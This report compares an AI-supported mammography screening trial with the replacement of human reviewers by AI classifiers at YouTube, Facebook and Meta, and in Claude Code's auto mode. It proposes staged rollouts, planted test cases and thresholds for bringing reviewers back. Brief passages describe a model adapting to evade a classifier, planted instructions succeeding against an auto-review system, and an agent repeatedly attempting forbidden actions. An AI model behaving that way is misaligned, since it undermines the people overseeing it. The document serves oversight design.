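In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the safeguards they set in advance. They could halt the trial if an analysis after 80,000 women showed that the AI group's detection rate had fallen from the usual 5 cancers per 1,000 women to 3. The actual rate was 6.1. They also watched for a drop in the share of women called back for further tests, which could have been an early sign of missed cancers.

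The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The researchers would accept at most 20% more of these with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

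| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI therefore replaced 44% of the readings. The rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI passed the non-inferiority test. The difference between 82 and 93 cancers could easily be due to chance, so the trial does not establish the "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's headline.

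The rise in recall is statistically significant but harder to interpret. The AI group had 68 cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the control group. Some cancers of this type would never have caused harm, so finding more of them raises recall without necessarily helping anyone. The number of interval cancers is a better measure because finding more harmless cases doesn't lower it.

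The trial did not test AI without radiologists. In the analysis of the first 80,000 women, 30,464 mammograms had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them, about one per 5,000 readings. Leaving those mammograms unread would have cut the remaining work by about two thirds and missed six of the 244 cancers found. A programme that left such mammograms unread would need a new trial.

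### What carries over to AI outputs

An operator can copy most of the trial's design: a margin and a stopping rule set in advance, random assignment, and a measure based on what happens after the check. It can also use a second reader only where the risk is high, as the trial did. But the results don't transfer, because mammograms differ from AI outputs in three important ways.

Mammograms are more stable than the outputs of an AI service, which can change with each new model. Every woman in the trial had images from one type of machine, and the same version of the AI scored them throughout. The trial's final results came out more than three years after the last woman joined. In that time, the operator of an AI service might replace both its model and its classifier several times, so operators need shorter tests that they can repeat.

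Unlike tumours, people who want harmful outputs adapt to detection software, and a model trained against the classifier may too. A test on last month's traffic can't show how well the classifier will do once people have learned what gets through.

Missed cancers usually become known because the woman develops symptoms, doctors diagnose her and a registry records the diagnosis. But the victim of a leaked password may never learn where it leaked from, and nobody may ever notice a subtle error in code. Without later evidence of what was missed, an operator has to pay for audit labels.

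The human baseline also differs. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years' experience could read a mammogram alone. Lång and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to less experienced readers. Many people who review AI outputs would fall into that group.

### Introducing the replacement in stages

A classifier that passes a test on planted cases can still fail when its decisions take effect, so the operator should start with a small share of users. If the new classifier actually misses 15% of harmful outputs instead of 9%, introducing it everywhere would let through 70 more of them a day than the current arrangement, or 980 over two weeks. Limiting it to a tenth of users would cut that to 98. If the operator picks that tenth at random, it can also compare those users directly with the rest, as the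 Swedish researchers did.

Anthropic rolled out auto mode by customer type instead. At first, users had to opt in. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans, but left it optional for large companies to give their administrators time to review the change. This limited the risk to customers with more to lose, but it is less useful as a test because customers on different plans do different work.

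The operator should keep its reviewers until the last stage has run long enough to reveal any harm. Paying them for a few more weeks reduces the savings, but it lets the operator reverse every earlier stage.

### When YouTube and Facebook sent reviewers home

In March 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic forced YouTube and Facebook to send reviewers home and replace much of their human review with automated removal, without any of these steps. There was no control group, and the pandemic probably also changed what people posted, so the figures from that period are weaker evidence than a trial.

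YouTube's software normally flags videos for human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, the company chose to let the software remove more videos without human review rather than limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could check. In violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, removals more than tripled.

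The figures for 2020 come from YouTube, Tubefilter (2020) and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Google (2022) gives the corresponding figures for a later quarter, after reviewers had returned.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 271,000 |
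| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 | 29,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 11% |

Half of the appeals in the second quarter of 2020 succeeded, so at least 161,000 removals were wrong. But fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, the total would be about 5.6 million. The true number is probably between the two, since people whose videos broke the rules have less reason to appeal. YouTube also limited the harm from its mistakes by not issuing strikes, its formal penalties against creators, for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules.

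Facebook's results varied by type of content. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* compares the first two quarters of 2020. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, gives more figures in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

| Items acted on, in millions | January–March | April–June | July–September |
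|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Action against hate speech rose because Facebook extended its automated detection to more languages. Action on suicide and child exploitation fell because Facebook relied heavily on human reviewers for that content, which was too graphic for them to review at home. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Rosen explains that automation can extend one reviewer's decision to many more posts, so losing a reviewer also meant losing the automated removals that would have followed. Silicon Republic quotes the company as saying the effect "compounds after a while".

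The recovery on Instagram supports this explanation, though Facebook was also improving its software then. The evidence from the Facebook platform is less clear. The number of suicide and self-injury items the company acted on there fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, but it had already fallen from 5 million to 1.7 million a quarter earlier, mostly while reviewers were still in their offices.

Facebook also lost much of its ability to measure its own errors. Appeals fell almost to zero because the company often couldn't offer them. It also couldn't estimate the prevalence of violent content and adult nudity, meaning the share of views that go to such content when it breaks the rules. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) attributes both problems to reduced review capacity. An operator should therefore reserve reviewer hours for auditing and keep them reserved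 when reviewers are scarce, because its error rate is most likely to change then.

### Meta's later replacement of moderators

Meta, Facebook's parent company, began a planned replacement of human moderators with AI in March 2026. Social Media Today's *Meta replaces moderation staff with AI, expands access to AI support bot* quotes its promise to use new AI systems once they "consistently perform better than our current methods", while relying less on outside contractors. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had taken over about half of the requests for human moderation. Meta planned to raise that to more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

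Meta says that in its tests these models made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations. But *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the systems often remove acceptable posts and do badly with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the newspaper's report that some teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff.

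Both accounts could be true. Suppose errors fell by 20% in nine tenths of decisions and rose by 50% in the rest, starting from the same rate. The total would fall by 13%, but users in the worst-served languages would see far more mistakes. Staff may also hear mostly about failures, and Meta has a commercial interest in reporting success. Results for each language and type of content, checked by someone outside the company, would help settle the question.

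Meta's regular reports don't yet do this. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* includes worldwide figures on enforcement precision for the first time. Precision is the share of removals that are correct, so it can rise while a platform misses more violations. A platform that removed only the most obvious violations would have high precision but low recall.

### What to watch afterwards

A test result applies to one version of a classifier on one kind of traffic. According to The Decoder, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. If Meta had tested only Gemini, the results would be weak evidence of how Muse Spark performs. Anthropic had a similar problem. In a test it commissioned, 5.83% of planted instructions succeeded against OpenAI's Auto-review, but OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review a week before Anthropic published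 the figure.

An operator should therefore rerun the test whenever the classifier or the model it checks changes. The Swedish researchers plan to store their mammograms so that they can try newer software on cases with known outcomes. Stored AI outputs can be used in the same way, but they go out of date, and a classifier may have been trained on them. A fresh batch of planted cases each week helps with both problems.

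The traffic or the classifier's performance can also drift, or change gradually, without any new version. A sudden change in the share of outputs flagged, or in the mix of languages and topics, is a reason to look closer. A steady flag rate doesn't prove that the classifier is still performing well, because new false alarms can offset violations it no longer catches.

Appeals reveal false alarms but not misses, since nobody appeals when a harmful output gets through. The number of appeals also depends on how easy it is to appeal. Facebook received fewer because it stopped offering them. The share of appeals that succeed is more informative, as its rise from 25% to 50% at YouTube shows, provided reviewers judge appeals the same way throughout.

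### Deciding in advance what brings reviewers back

If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, during a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the run if no user is there to ask. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance of three independent false alarms in a row is about one in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest that Claude keeps trying something forbidden or that the classifier has misunderstood the task, and either is a good reason to involve a person. But false alarms alone would reach the 20-block limit after about 5,000 harmless actions, so a very long session could trigger the fallback with nothing wrong.

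Only blocks trigger this rule, so it would never catch a classifier that began approving everything. An operator therefore also needs a rule based on misses. Suppose it tests the new classifier on 200 fresh planted cases a week and brings reviewers back if the classifier misses 30 or more. If the true miss rate stayed at 9%, chance alone would trigger the rule about once in five years. If the rate rose to 15%, the rule would be triggered in about half of all weeks. If it rose only to 11%, just over the limit, the rule would be triggered in about one week in 20, so the operator would also have to add up results over several months to detect a rise that small.

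The value of falling back to human review depends on how much review that restores. In June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had told it to allow any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly equivalent. Auto mode sets such rules aside, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode, so these users would return to very little review.

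Bringing back a whole workforce is also slow. If the new classifier's recall fell to 85%, the operator would need 41,667 reviews a day, or about 231 people. Hiring and training them at 20 a week would take nearly 12 weeks, during which roughly 2,000 more harmful outputs would get through than the limit allows. Facebook had trained reviewers to call on, but enforcement on Instagram still did not recover until the next quarter. A company that has ended its contracts with moderators would probably take longer, and those it rehires may be out of practice.

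The operator therefore also needs a response that works immediately. It can lower the classifier's threshold and accept more false alarms for a while, as YouTube in effect did, or suspend the riskiest features. It can also keep a small team to label audits, handle appeals and train newcomers. Thirty reviewers would cost $5,400 a day, leaving about $7,900 of the $13,333 that the operator saved by switching.
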